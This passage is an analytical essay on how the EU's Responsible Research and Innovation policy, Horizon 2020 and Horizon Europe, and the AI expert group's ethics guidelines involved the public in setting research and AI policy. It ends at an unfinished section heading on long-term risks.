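# Responsible Research and Innovation and Public Input in European AI Policy

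## Responsible Research and Innovation in Horizon 2020

Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) is a policy of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that aims to align research and innovation with society's values, needs and expectations while the work is still under way. The Commission introduced the idea in 2011 and made it a priority of Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme for 2014 to 2020. Horizon 2020 funded work on artificial intelligence and robotics, among many other fields, so RRI offers an early test of whether the public helped to choose what AI is for or the EU mostly wrote rules for systems whose purposes others had already settled. The same question applies to Horizon Europe, the programme that followed, to the expert group that wrote the Commission's AI ethics guidelines, and to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

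Three questions matter for each case: when the EU asked people for their views, whom it asked, and what, if anything, their answers could change, such as a research budget or the wording of a law. The timing limits what people can usefully say. People who comment on a finished face recognition system can ask for better accuracy or limits on its use, while people consulted before the research has a budget can ask why public money should go to face recognition at all. Upstream engagement means involving the public at that earlier point, and downstream consultation means asking for their views once a draft, product or law exists.

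### Where RRI came from

*An unfinished journey?* (Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten, 2021) is the best inside account of RRI's history. Owen and von Schomberg helped to create RRI, von Schomberg as a Commission official. They know how the decisions were made, but they also prefer the more ambitious version of the policy, which was not adopted.

The origins of Responsible Research and Innovation in Horizon 2020 go back to controversies over food. By 2001, BSE ("mad cow disease"), foot-and-mouth disease, dioxins in poultry and the dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops had damaged public trust in scientific institutions, and the Commission published a White Paper on governance that promised closer ties with citizens. Officials saw new technology as essential to European competitiveness and wanted the public to accept it. There was also a belief that early criticism would improve research,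 and that people in a democracy ought to have a say in it. These motives conflict, because an institution that consults people to win their acceptance has little reason to let them refuse.

The main lesson of the GM controversy was that governments and companies had set their research agendas without enough outside involvement and had paid too little attention to lay concerns. Nanotechnology had large economic promise but was also highly uncertain, and it looked like a chance to do better. In *See-through Science* (2004), a pamphlet for the British think tank Demos, James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis argued for involving the public earlier. They wrote that public engagement tended to come late and focus on risk, although people also wanted to know who needed a technology, who would control it and who would benefit. The Commission took up part of this argument in 2005, when it invited proposals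 for research that would build public deliberation into work on emerging technologies. One of the projects it funded, DEEPEN, brought members of the public and nanoscientists together to discuss the ethics of nanotechnology.

Early engagement gives people less to discuss, because they have to form a view of a technology that may not exist yet.

On 16 May 2011 the Commission's research directorate opened a two-day workshop in Brussels on "responsible research and innovation" (RRI). Few if any of the delegates, mostly academics and science policy officials, had heard the phrase. The Commission did not yet have an RRI policy, and the director who welcomed the delegates asked them to help define the term. Von Schomberg circulated what became the standard definition the same year. It describes RRI as an open process in which innovators and the rest of society become "mutually responsive", so that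 innovation and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. Social desirability is the most demanding of these criteria, because a regulator can find a product safe and lawful without asking whether society wants it.

### Four dimensions and six keys

Academics and the Commission developed the idea in different directions. The leading academic version, *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013) by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, sets out four dimensions. Anticipation means systematically considering, early on, what a line of research might lead to. Inclusion means bringing the public and other outsiders into that discussion. Reflexivity means that researchers and institutions examine their own assumptions and purposes, and responsiveness is the capacity to change course as a result. The framework depends on responsiveness, because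 a project can anticipate, include and reflect at length and then carry on exactly as planned.

The Commission instead put RRI into practice through six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access to results, ethics and governance. These only loosely match the academic version. As Owen and colleagues point out, the earlier frameworks barely covered science education and did not cover gender. A research team could also do well on most of the keys by publishing openly, balancing its staff by gender, visiting schools and passing an ethics check, without anyone outside the team questioning what the research was for.

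The Commission chose the keys largely because they matched lines of work already under way in Science in Society, the existing funding programme, so the staff who ran it could continue under a new name. The keys were also easy for researchers to recognise and for officials to measure. In 2015 a Commission expert group drew up indicators of progress on RRI and tried to widen them to cover social justice and sustainability, but in practice measurement stayed tied to the keys. The Commission dropped governance, the key most concerned with who decides, from its working list because it seemed too hard to implement.

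Before Horizon 2020 began, the Commission set out four options for RRI, ranging from business as usual to a legally binding initiative. It chose the second, "improved business as usual". This was a modest choice, but it had substance. Women's under-representation in science was a real problem, and universities may achieve more with a specific key, such as gender equality, than with a philosophy they cannot act on.

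Funding was also modest by the programme's standards. Science with and for Society (SwafS), which succeeded Science in Society and funded most of Horizon 2020's work on RRI, had €462 million of the programme's nearly €80 billion, or about 0.6 per cent. It did not continue as a separate programme after 2020. RRI was also a "cross-cutting issue", which every other part of Horizon 2020 was supposed to take into account. By 2020 about €1.88 billion had gone to more than 1,100 projects that touched on RRI. That total includes work on topics such as gender balance and open access, so public engagement can account for only part of it.

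### What happened between strategy and scoring

The figure of €1.88 billion comes from *Improve alignment of research policy and societal values*, a paper by Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues published in *Science* in July 2020 and funded by Horizon 2020 itself. The study examined whether a priority that the Commission had declared for the whole programme reached the people who award grants.

To find out, they traced RRI from Horizon 2020's strategy papers, through the work programmes and calls for proposals that set out what the Commission will fund, to the criteria evaluators use to score each proposal. They looked for the six keys in documents at every level, across all 19 themes and all three funding periods. They also interviewed 257 people from seven stakeholder groups. Finally, they used text-mining software to search the stated objectives of 13,644 projects for ten to twelve keywords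 per key, and gave every project a score on each key.

RRI was visible in Horizon 2020's strategy papers, weaker in the calls for proposals, and largely absent from the criteria for scoring them. Most references to it either showed a poor understanding of what the Commission meant or used the term as what Novitzky and colleagues call an "empty signifier", a label with no agreed content. The researchers attribute these problems to a concept that was still changing, poor training, and competing goals such as scientific excellence and economic value.

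The missing evaluation criteria probably did the most damage, because applicants write for evaluators. If evaluators give no credit for involving the public, a page on public involvement takes space from something that does earn credit.

Novitzky and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. It is a snapshot, so it cannot trace change over time or establish causes. They would have liked more interviews and case studies, and Horizon 2020 was still running when they collected their data. They also call the progress made "nontrivial", given how science has traditionally worked. The text-mining is further limited because keywords record what applicants wrote, which may be a poor guide to what they did. A team that works closely with patients but never uses the vocabulary will score low. But the documents and interviews do not have this weakness, and they show a similar gap between declared policy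 and practice.

Novitzky and colleagues cite a survey of more than 3,100 European researchers who held Horizon 2020 grants, the vast majority of whom did not know the concept of RRI. They stress that this does not make the researchers irresponsible. An ecologist, for example, may work with farmers for years without knowing the term. But it is hard to credit the policy with steering research when most of the researchers had not heard of it.

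Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020*, examine eight parts of the programme more closely, using documents and 112 interviews. Four of them also worked on the *Science* article, so their study is not an independent check on it. They show that the uptake of RRI varied across the programme. In food and agriculture research, where projects already involved farmers, companies and others, RRI made it into the evaluation criteria. At the European Research Council, which funds basic research on scientific excellence alone, it was missing at every level. One interviewee there described it as an unnecessary burden that took up valuable space in an application.

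The programme documents for security research listed citizens among the groups that projects should involve. Tabarés and colleagues found that in practice the "citizens" were practitioners, public authorities and industry representatives.

### AI and robotics

The part of Horizon 2020 most relevant to AI was its €13 billion line for industrial technologies, which covered information and communications technology, nanotechnology, advanced materials and space. Tabarés and colleagues found no reference to RRI as a concept in the programme, its calls or the evaluation criteria, though some individual projects took up parts of it. Interviewees generally agreed that ethics mattered, but they worried that open access rules and ethical standards would put them at a disadvantage against competitors. They described their contribution to society mainly in economic terms. These findings describe the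 setting in which much AI research took place, but they do not separate AI from the other technologies in the line.

According to Owen and colleagues, Commission officials who worked on digital technology had concluded around the start of the 2010s that the usual approach of attaching a study of ethical, legal and social issues to a technical project was inadequate for fields such as AI, robotics and brain simulation. They wanted something broader and more open, but got a handful of modestly funded projects that ran alongside the technical ones. One promoted RRI across ICT research, another dealt with responsible and ethical learning in robotics, and a third with user engagement in large trials of internet-connected devices.

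Owen and colleagues describe these as "sister projects". They accompanied the core research consortia, gave them access to a wider range of disciplines, and collected lessons about RRI itself. The arrangement had some uses, but it let the technical teams decide the aims of the technical work. A sister project could advise a robotics consortium on how to involve future users, but it was poorly placed to question whether the robot was worth building.

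Owen and colleagues conclude that such efforts "have not created a self-sustaining culture of RRI". This admission is more credible because the passage draws on text by Robert Madelin, who headed the Commission's digital directorate and had backed RRI's inclusion in Horizon 2020. Owen and colleagues also don't name any AI or robotics project that changed direction because of what members of the public said.

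### CIMULACT: citizens propose research topics

Citizens were able to propose research in one large exercise, CIMULACT (Citizen and Multi-Actor Consultation on Horizon 2020), which ran from 2015 to 2018 with Commission funding. The Danish Board of Technology, which specialises in public participation, coordinated it. The project aimed to feed citizens' wishes into the Horizon 2020 calls for 2018 to 2020. Because it is difficult to discuss technologies that do not exist yet, CIMULACT left them out of the opening question. Participants instead described a future they would like to live in, and research that might help bring it about was identified in later stages.

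Organisers in 30 countries (the 28 states then in the EU, plus Norway and Switzerland) each brought together about 36 people with a mix of ages, genders, education, occupations and home regions. They were after variety, and did not claim a statistically representative sample. In all, 1,088 citizens took part in this first round, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a summary on the Commission's portal for research results. Hebáková, Ratinger and colleagues (2018), in *Report on the impact of the project*, describe how their visions became research topics:

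| Date | Who took part | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 to January 2016 | 1,088 citizens at 30 national workshops | 179 visions of a desirable future |
| February 2016 | 26 project partners and 11 outside experts | 26 social needs, merged into 12 |
| April 2016 | About 100 citizens, experts and project partners | 48 outlines of research programmes |
| August to October 2016 | 977 citizens, experts, stakeholders and policy makers at workshops; 3,458 people online | Comments, additions and ratings |
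| December 2016 | 46 project partners, 11 experts, 2 advisers and 16 Commission officers | 23 research topics |

Only citizens took part in the first round. Specialists joined them in the middle rounds, and the list of people who settled the final 23 topics includes no citizens.

It is harder to establish how much of this reached the funding calls. The introduction to the European Commission's *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020* mentions CIMULACT. CORDIS's *New directions for involving citizens in research and innovation agendas* treats this as a sign that the Commission had built central parts of the citizens' visions into its plans, but a mention is thin evidence for that. After the work programme came out, *Towards citizen-based research agendas*, by the Danish Board of Technology, which coordinated CIMULACT, called the extent of the uptake "still unclear". CIMULACT was also only one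 of many inputs. The same introduction refers to a stakeholder consultation for Horizon 2020's interim evaluation that drew close to 3,500 replies and more than 300 position papers.

Hebáková and colleagues, who worked for one of the project's partners, tried to measure the effect directly. They compared the 23 topics with the Commission's published funding calls and found that 15 overlapped. As they acknowledge, the overlap does not show that anyone used the citizens' work. Citizens and officials can want the same things, such as healthier food and better transport, without consulting each other.

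They therefore surveyed 215 policy officers, of whom 23 answered in full. Seven of those had followed CIMULACT closely, and three had used its results. One of the three reported merging three CIMULACT topics into one funding topic. Hebáková and colleagues also say that the transport programme explicitly traced several of its research priorities to the citizens' visions. Too few officers replied to estimate how often the results were used across the Commission, but the survey does show that some citizens' ideas made it into funded calls. In other cases, officials used the results only to justify topics they had already chosen.

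Timing was part of the problem. The exercise was designed to be upstream, but its most usable product, the final topics, reached the Commission about ten months before it published the work programme, when officers had already drafted many of the calls. Officials told Hebáková and colleagues that such results need to arrive more than a year ahead.

There is even less evidence about AI. Hebáková and colleagues compared the citizens' topics only with the seven programmes on "societal challenges" such as health, food and energy, and left out the industrial line that funded ICT. The final 23 topics did not include "Data for all", a draft topic for research into how citizens could use data to take part in collective decisions. The final topic closest to the question of what digital technology should be for was "Technology as a means of well-being", one of the eight for which Hebáková and colleagues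 found no matching call.

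## What Horizon Europe kept and what it dropped

In April 2012 Máire Geoghegan-Quinn, then the EU's research commissioner, told a conference in Odense, Denmark, that research must respond to society's needs and reflect its values. She wanted RRI to run through all of Horizon 2020. But von Schomberg left the department in charge of RRI that year, and others soon followed. According to Owen and colleagues, the staff who stayed lacked the means and backing to take the policy much beyond the six keys.

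Von Schomberg co-wrote that account, so he is judging the effect of his own departure. The narrowing had also begun while Geoghegan-Quinn, RRI's most senior supporter, was in office, since she referred to the six keys in her Odense speech.

### Open science takes over

Her successor, Carlos Moedas, published different priorities in 2015 as "Open Science, Open Innovation and Open to the World", and in 2016 the EU's governments adopted the open science agenda in the Council. Open science means sharing knowledge and data as early as possible, among researchers and with people outside universities who can contribute. It includes citizen science, in which lay people work with scientists. Universities reward researchers mainly for publications and give them little credit for working openly, a problem that RRI had largely left alone but that supporters of open science took on.

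Owen and colleagues hope that a research system open to outsiders will become more responsive to them, and they regard responsiveness as a necessary step towards responsibility. But they concede that open science can have different aims, such as making research more efficient and reliable. For example, a laboratory could publish all the code and data behind an emotion recognition system without having given outsiders a say in whether to build it.

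In 2018 the Commission proposed Horizon Europe without a separate SwafS programme. Supporters campaigned to save SwafS but failed. The programme had been small, so losing its money probably mattered less than losing its dedicated staff and calls for proposals on science and society. From 2021, public engagement had to fit into programmes that existed for other purposes.

### What survived in the rules

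Horizon Europe retained the promise to involve the public, at least in writing. Owen and colleagues quote a 2018 European Parliament text of the regulation, under which the public and civil society groups were to take part in "co-designing and co-creating" the agendas and content of responsible research. This was to happen throughout the programme and through dedicated activities in the part that supports the European Research Area, the EU's attempt to create a single market for research.

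The word "agendas" makes this a promise of upstream engagement, stronger than any in the six keys. But it appears in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the purpose of an EU law. A recital can guide how courts and officials read the law, but citizens cannot use it to demand a role in drafting a research call.

The Commission also defines public involvement more narrowly than the recital suggests. The glossary to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) explains how strategic plans become research topics. "Co-design" involves outside stakeholders and the public, while "co-creation" takes place "among Commission services". The public therefore contributes early, and officials then work out the topics among themselves. CIMULACT had ended similarly, with no citizens among the people who settled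 its final list.

The change most likely to affect researchers' behaviour was in how proposals are scored. Horizon 2020's evaluation criteria largely left out RRI. Horizon Europe requires applicants to describe their open science practices, which evaluators judge as part of a proposal's scientific excellence. Owen and colleagues note that this assessment also covers the engagement of citizens, civil society and end users, and that Horizon Europe may be the first public funding programme to score open science in this way.

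This partly repairs the worst fault of the earlier policy, because applicants can now earn credit for a page on public involvement. But open access and data management count towards the same credit, and evaluators assess whether each practice is appropriate to the project. A team building a new type of computer chip could reasonably argue that it has little to ask the public. Evaluators also score proposals after the Commission has published the call, so applicants earn credit for involving people in a project whose topic officials have already chosen.

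Horizon Europe's other new opening for public involvement was its five "missions", programmes that each have a public goal and a deadline. They cover cancer, climate adaptation, ocean restoration, soil health, and climate-neutral cities. Their designers meant citizens and stakeholders to help shape the research. None is about AI or digital technology, so the part of Horizon Europe most committed to public involvement has had little influence on what AI is for.

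The Commission also still funds some work dedicated to engagement. A 2026 call titled "Fostering citizen engagement for more responsible and democratic R&I" would have fitted easily into SwafS, though one call does not replace a seven-year programme that paid for some 150 RRI projects.

### What the Commission counted

The Commission's interim evaluation, published in April 2025, has the best available figures on how much engagement takes place. By January 2025, 1,636 projects had reported involving EU citizens or end users, or 49 per cent of those that had supplied the information. Among mission projects, the share was 67 per cent.

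These percentages are less impressive than they look. If 1,636 projects are 49 per cent of those that had supplied the information, only about 3,300 of the more than 15,000 projects with signed grant agreements had done so. The rest may involve people too, since most projects were still at an early stage and only 6.6 per cent had finished. The category "end users" is also broad and can include a hospital or a company that will use the product. The only similar figure for Horizon 2020, 2.9 per cent in 2017, covers civil society organisations alone, so the two numbers do not show that engagement has grown seventeenfold.

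A survey of grant holders supports this. In an annex on engagement, the European Commission reports that 47.7 per cent of the projects that replied, or 2,537 of them, planned to engage citizens. That is a large number, even if some did not follow through. Neither figure measures how many projects changed anything as a result.

The annex is more informative about the kind of engagement each part of the programme encourages. Horizon Europe divides most of its collaborative research into six thematic clusters. In food and agriculture, 39 per cent of the topics for 2023 and 2024 required projects to work with the groups concerned, much as in Horizon 2020. Security projects must include public bodies and security practitioners, who are again the people most likely to buy or operate the technology. In one part of the energy and transport cluster, engagement focuses more on raising awareness and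 encouraging people to adopt new technologies than on involving them in the design.

Much AI research fits within Cluster 4, which covers digital technology, industry and space. Its projects involve "local stakeholders" to make results easier to scale up and replicate elsewhere. This aim is sensible for a technology that already works, but involvement at that stage comes too late for anyone to question whether the technology is worth having.

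The missions offer more encouraging cases. The cancer mission held a dialogue with over 100 young survivors about the problems they face during and after treatment, and the European Commission links this work to a 2024 research call on the late effects of cancer in adolescents and young adults. This is the clearest case in the evaluation of people outside research influencing what researchers study. It was also a favourable case, because the survivors could draw on their own experience and did not have to imagine a future technology. Other activities, such as a soil manifesto with 3,400 signatories, had less to do with research agendas. Stakeholders told the Commission in 2023 that the missions' governance was cumbersome and lacked transparency.

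### Where AI comes in

The annex on engagement does not mention AI. In the main text, AI appears mostly as a tool that projects are building. ITHACA, for example, is developing an online platform that uses AI to help people discuss local government, with attention to fairness and the needs of vulnerable groups. The platform may well give residents more influence over their town council, which is different from influence over AI research.

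Two other projects are closer to ordinary technology development. MELISSA is building an AI system that adjusts the daily insulin treatment of people with diabetes, and ODYSSEUS combines drones, portable scanners and AI so that border authorities can check identities and vehicles remotely. The European Commission describes the experts behind MELISSA and the benefits of ODYSSEUS to travellers, but it does not report that patients or travellers helped decide what either project should do. They may have helped, since the summaries are short and illustrative, but the Commission would have had good reason to mention it in an evaluation that presents engagement as an achievement.

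The most promising opportunity for public input was a citizens' event on 1 December 2022, which fed into Horizon Europe's strategic plan for 2025 to 2027. One of its three themes was the "digital and technological transition". The event took place more than a year before the Commission adopted the plan in March 2024. Officials had told CIMULACT's evaluators that citizens' views needed to arrive early. The Commission records that citizens "provided feedback", but does not give the number who took part or any change that resulted.

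An open consultation on the 2025 work programme, held over three weeks in spring 2024, drew 2,222 contributions from 1,052 respondents. Respondents could comment on every cluster, but the Commission had already written the strategic orientations they were responding to.

### The programme after 2027

The next framework programme, also called Horizon Europe, will run from 2028 to 2034. The European Commission published the draft law, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), in July 2025 with a proposed budget of €175 billion. None of the draft's 38 recitals repeats the promise that citizens will help to design research agendas. Public involvement remains in the definition of open science, which includes "involving citizens and end users in research and innovation", but the article that encourages open science spells out only open access to publications,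 data and other results.

The Commission's proposal keeps other parts of RRI, including ethics checks, gender equality and open access, which had all been among the keys. It also includes foresight, through an "Observatory of emerging technologies" that will inform the planning of collaborative research. The Commission describes the observatory as an internal capacity, so it offers anticipation without the public discussion that RRI's founders wanted to go with it.

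The part of the budget named "Competitiveness and Society" would receive about €76 billion, with €68 billion for competitiveness and €7.6 billion for society. The competitiveness share includes almost €17 billion for digital research, which would share its work programmes with a new European Competitiveness Fund. The Commission also suggests a list of "moonshots", one of which is the next generation of AI, to be "developed by, with, and for European scientists and industry". This wording resembles the name "Science with and for Society" but does not mention society.

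The Commission did consult before writing the proposal. Between February and May 2025 it received 2,034 survey responses, 26 per cent of them from EU citizens. However, the consultation was about EU funding for competitiveness, so the main purpose of the money was already set in the question.

Governments and members of the European Parliament can still change the text. The Council of the European Union's *Third Presidency compromise text on the Competitiveness and Society Pillar* (2025), a draft from November, contains wording on participatory research to foster "societal relevance and acceptance". Seeking relevance would give people some influence over the research, whereas seeking acceptance means getting them to welcome its results. The draft also proposes that the programme "may" support research for the missions, and says it is time to put their best solutions to use.

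The Council agreed a partial negotiating position on 26 June 2026, according to Κωστάκη's Cyprus News Agency report, *Το Συμβούλιο της ΕΕ συμφώνησε στη θέση του για το νέο πρόγραμμα* (2026). The budget was the harder issue, and earlier that month the Cypriot presidency had suggested just under €168 billion, according to News.at's *EU-Forschungsbudget* (2026).

Parliament's research committee asked for €200 billion when it adopted its position on 10 November. *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the committee also wants a council of at least 30 independent experts from science, industry and civil society. The council would advise on priorities and on how to divide the money, and help draft calls for proposals. Citizens lacked these powers in CIMULACT, and the plan would give some access to them to civil society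 organisations but not to ordinary residents. The full Parliament still had to approve the committee's position, and talks could not begin until governments had agreed their own mandate, including the overall funding.

### Absorbed or abandoned?

One reading is that RRI disappeared as a label because its content became routine. The scoring of open science supports this reading, as does a current pilot on "Societal Readiness", meaning how well new technologies fit the society that will use them. The European Commission is running the pilot in eight climate, energy and transport topics, with an estimated eighteen projects, and will use the results to decide whether to extend it to other fields. The other reading is that the Commission gave up RRI when it closed SwafS, and that the remaining policies are older ones that would have existed anyway.

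The first reading fits ethics, gender equality and open access, which are now ordinary conditions of funding, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that citizens should share in choosing what to research. That idea appeared in a recital with few provisions to implement it, and the Commission's 2025 proposal omits even the recital. "Abandoned" is still slightly misleading, because the Commission never adopted this part of RRI as general practice. It had opted for "improved business as usual" before Horizon 2020 began.

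Weak implementation explains RRI's decline better than the vagueness of the concept, which critics often blame. Many officials and researchers did find RRI confusing, but open science is also imprecise, covering everything from data storage to citizen involvement, and it was still included in the scoring of proposals. Most grant holders had never heard of the RRI policy, so few of them would probably have defended it when SwafS came under threat. But the Commission had chosen weak implementation, and that choice still needs explaining.

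RRI's loss of patrons helps explain the timing. Open science had an active commissioner behind it while officials were preparing Horizon Europe, and RRI no longer did. This cannot be the full explanation, because the six keys date from Geoghegan-Quinn's time and most of the money for RRI was spent after its early backers had moved on.

Concern about competitiveness best explains the 2025 proposal. The Commission bases it partly on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy, and *Parliament delivers on Draghi with €200bn Research Programme* (2026), from the EPP Group, the largest in Parliament, presents the higher budget as a way of carrying out his recommendations. Draghi's report came six years after the Commission had left SwafS out of its plans, so it cannot have caused that decision, but the concern was much older than the report. Since the early 2000s, officials had valued public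 engagement partly because they hoped it would help new technologies succeed in the market, which made the policy vulnerable once they found more direct ways to pursue the same goal.

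## The Commission's expert group on AI and its consultations

In March 2018 the Commission invited applications to join a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). It wanted the group to write ethics guidelines for people who develop or use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for the EU and its member governments. On 25 April the Commission published an AI strategy that aimed to boost investment in AI, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework. The Commission had decided that Europe needed more AI before the experts met, and their job was to advise on how to develop it well.

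Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, gives a detailed account of what followed. Nathalie Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission, so she knows how the drafting went, but she also defends the result against its critics. Rugani (2023), in *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance*, concentrates on the consultations. These were the main steps:

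| Date | Step | Already settled |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | The Commission appoints 52 experts from nearly 500 applicants and opens the European AI Alliance | The two tasks, the timetable and the goal of more investment |
| September 2018 | Alliance members send 40 replies for the group's first workshop | The five topics for discussion |
| 18 December 2018 to 1 February 2019 | The group publishes draft guidelines and receives 506 contributions | "Trustworthy AI" as the goal, and non-binding guidelines as the means |
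| 8 April 2019 | The group publishes the final guidelines | A deadline that left no time to test their checklist |
| 26 June to 1 December 2019 | Over 350 stakeholders take part in a pilot of the checklist | The ethical principles, and the investment recommendations, which came out the day the pilot began |
| 17 July 2020 | The group presents the final checklist | Nearly everything else |

The members came from 28 countries, and 44 per cent were women. They included academics, company representatives, trade unionists and consumer advocates. The Commission was recruiting experts, so people with no professional stake in AI had to take part by other means.

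### The AI Alliance and the people who replied

The main route was the European AI Alliance, an online forum where members could post ideas, discuss documents and exchange views with the experts. Anyone could register. On the form that Rugani describes, which may have changed since 2018, applicants can join in their own name but must choose an interest to represent. The options include government, industry, academia, trade unions, consumer organisations and churches, but not citizens. The Alliance had 2,656 participants in early February 2019 and later grew to more than 4,000.

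The Commission asked Alliance members for ideas before there was a draft, ahead of the workshop on 20 September 2018. Sioli, the Commission's director for AI, reports in the blog post *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI* that officials passed all 40 replies to the experts. This was the closest the process came to upstream engagement. The five topics were trusted AI, transparency and accountability, uptake by industry, infrastructure, and example uses for the guidelines. Members could add ideas of their own, such as a European certification scheme, but the topics did not include which kinds of AI Europe should develop.

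The consultation on the draft was much larger and was also open to people outside the Alliance. The web page for the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) offered the full text in English and summaries in languages such as Bulgarian, Czech and Danish, so people who could not read English had only a summary to comment on.

Rugani counts 506 contributions, while the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper issued with the final guidelines, gives 511 respondents. The Commission says these included organisations, associations, companies, research institutes, individuals and others, but not how many there were of each. It published the replies of people who consented, so a partial count may be possible, but the official total does not show what share of respondents were ordinary residents.

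Some of the known respondents were specialists. CLAIRE, a network of AI researchers, had nine experts analyse the draft, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published its recommendations in *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Churches also replied. The consultation ran for about six weeks, over Christmas and New Year, and three church bodies objected to its timing and length, according to the European Commission's *Comments from members of the Art.17 Dialogue on the Ethics Guidelines*.

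### What the comments changed

The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had five ethical principles and ten requirements for AI systems, which the final version reduced to four principles and seven requirements. The group dropped the principle of "do good" because it could not be a duty in every case, for example in basic research. It added a requirement on society and the environment, and a section on what to do when principles conflict. Commenters found the slogan "made in Europe" too narrow because they wanted the same ethical standards for imported systems.

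The consultation's clearest effect was on how the guidelines distinguish law from ethics. The draft had two components of trustworthy AI. One combined obeying the law with respecting ethical principles, and the other was technical robustness. Many commenters said this confused law with ethics, and some saw a risk that companies would treat voluntary ethics as a substitute for regulation. The group set up a small legal task force to review the text, and the final guidelines have three separate components, under which AI should be lawful, ethical and robust.

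Rugani's claim that the Alliance "literally steered" the experts' work is too strong. Government representatives also commented on the draft at a meeting in January 2019, and members of the group raised points of their own. Some of the additions built on the draft, which already mentioned environmental harm under "do no harm", for example, and told developers to document trade-offs. *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a comparison on the legal blog Inside Privacy, found that the final version kept many of the draft's core elements. The consultation could settle little where commenters disagreed, as when some found the draft too negative about AI and others found it too optimistic.

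Comments could not change some other matters. Many people objected that the guidelines would not be binding, and Smuha replies that this criticism was "misplaced or, at the very least, wrongly addressed", because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and expert groups cannot make law. She is right about the group's powers, but this means that the Commission's consultation sent one of the main objections to people who could not act on it.

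The group also had a fixed timetable of nine months to produce the guidelines while preparing a second report, and some of its members criticised the schedule. Another Commission group had the same amount of time but needed agreement among nine members, compared with 52 in this group.

The comments also did not change the Commission's economic reasons for wanting ethical AI. ETNO, which represents telecoms companies, welcomed ethics as a possible competitive advantage for European products. But the Protestant church in Germany (EKD 2019) called the draft "quite application-oriented and business-friendly" and criticised it for giving concrete examples of AI's opportunities while staying vague about its risks. In April the Commission was still presenting trustworthy AI as a "brand" that would help European companies compete.

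### The pilot and the investment recommendations

The guidelines end with an assessment list, a set of questions that developers can use to check a system against each requirement. The group had wanted to test the list on a few real applications before publishing it but ran out of time, so it proposed a pilot, and the Commission agreed. Participants gave feedback through a survey, interviews and the Alliance. The final list is more detailed, with more guidance on legal compliance and on handling particular risks.

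This probably made the list more useful to developers. But the pilot offered little to anyone else, even though the Commission had invited individuals to join. Developers had to consider, for example, what kinds of attack their system might be vulnerable to. Only someone with inside knowledge of a system can answer that, usually after someone else has decided to build it.

The group's policy and investment recommendations had more to do with what AI would be for. They covered research funding as well as regulation, at a time when the Commission wanted public and private investment in AI to reach at least €20 billion a year. Yet there is no sign that the public saw a draft. The Commission's summary of the group's work mentions detailed feedback on the guidelines, but says only that material from the forum "helped define" the other documents. Smuha and Rugani do not mention a consultation on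 the recommendations either.

Alliance members were able to comment on industry uptake and infrastructure in September 2018, which gave them some early influence over this part of the work. The subject next came up at the Alliance's first assembly on 26 June 2019, when the expert group presented its 33 finished recommendations. The Commission had invited public comment on the ethics of AI but relied mainly on the experts for advice on investment.

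### Red lines and "ethics washing"

This made the choice of experts more important. In *No red lines*, an article published in English by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives among the 52 members, 23 of them from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM. They also counted ten members from consumer and civil rights groups and just four ethicists. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, a member of the group, complained that it included no academic expert on data protection.

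The sharpest dispute was over "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting them. Their proposals covered research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger and Pachl said industry members then pressed the group to delete the term. Pachl named the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, as a leading opponent.

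The draft supports part of this account. All four subjects appear in it, but under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", with a note that members could not agree on how serious the concerns were. The group had therefore begun to retreat from red lines before the consultation, and respondents had no list of proposed bans to support or reject. However, the group specifically asked for their views on this section. Elsewhere, the draft kept one firm rule, that governments should never systematically score their citizens.

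Smuha's main defence is that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no set of interests could impose its views on the others. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but none did. She adds that members often did not divide by type of organisation on some of the most controversial points.

These are good arguments against the idea that industry outvoted everyone else. But when a group works by consensus, a few determined opponents can block a ban that most members would accept, although this group's rules did allow a vote if consensus failed. The lack of dissenting opinions is also weak evidence of agreement, because Metzinger did not write one even though the guidelines disappointed him. He still thought they were the best document on the subject in the world.

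Metzinger also complained that the final text contained no non-negotiable principles. Smuha is more convincing on this point. She quotes a passage stating that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that where there is no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form". This is a real limit, but it is weaker than a red line because it doesn't name forbidden uses in advance. Each developer judges its own system, and nobody can enforce the result.

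Metzinger called the wider problem "ethics washing", meaning that companies take part in ethical debates to delay or prevent regulation. Smuha answers that many EU laws already applied to AI and that the Commission had never promised to hold back new ones. The same experts also recommended, in June 2019, that the EU consider mandatory traceability, audits and advance checks for AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives. The Commission proposed a binding law in 2021, so the guidelines did not prevent regulation.

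The ethics guidelines may have delayed work on laws a little. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. But it still delivered its recommendations by the middle of 2019, as planned, so the interruption cannot have caused much delay. Some companies may well have hoped that voluntary ethics would be enough, but the outcome does not show that the group's work served that purpose.

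### Long-term risks in a footnote

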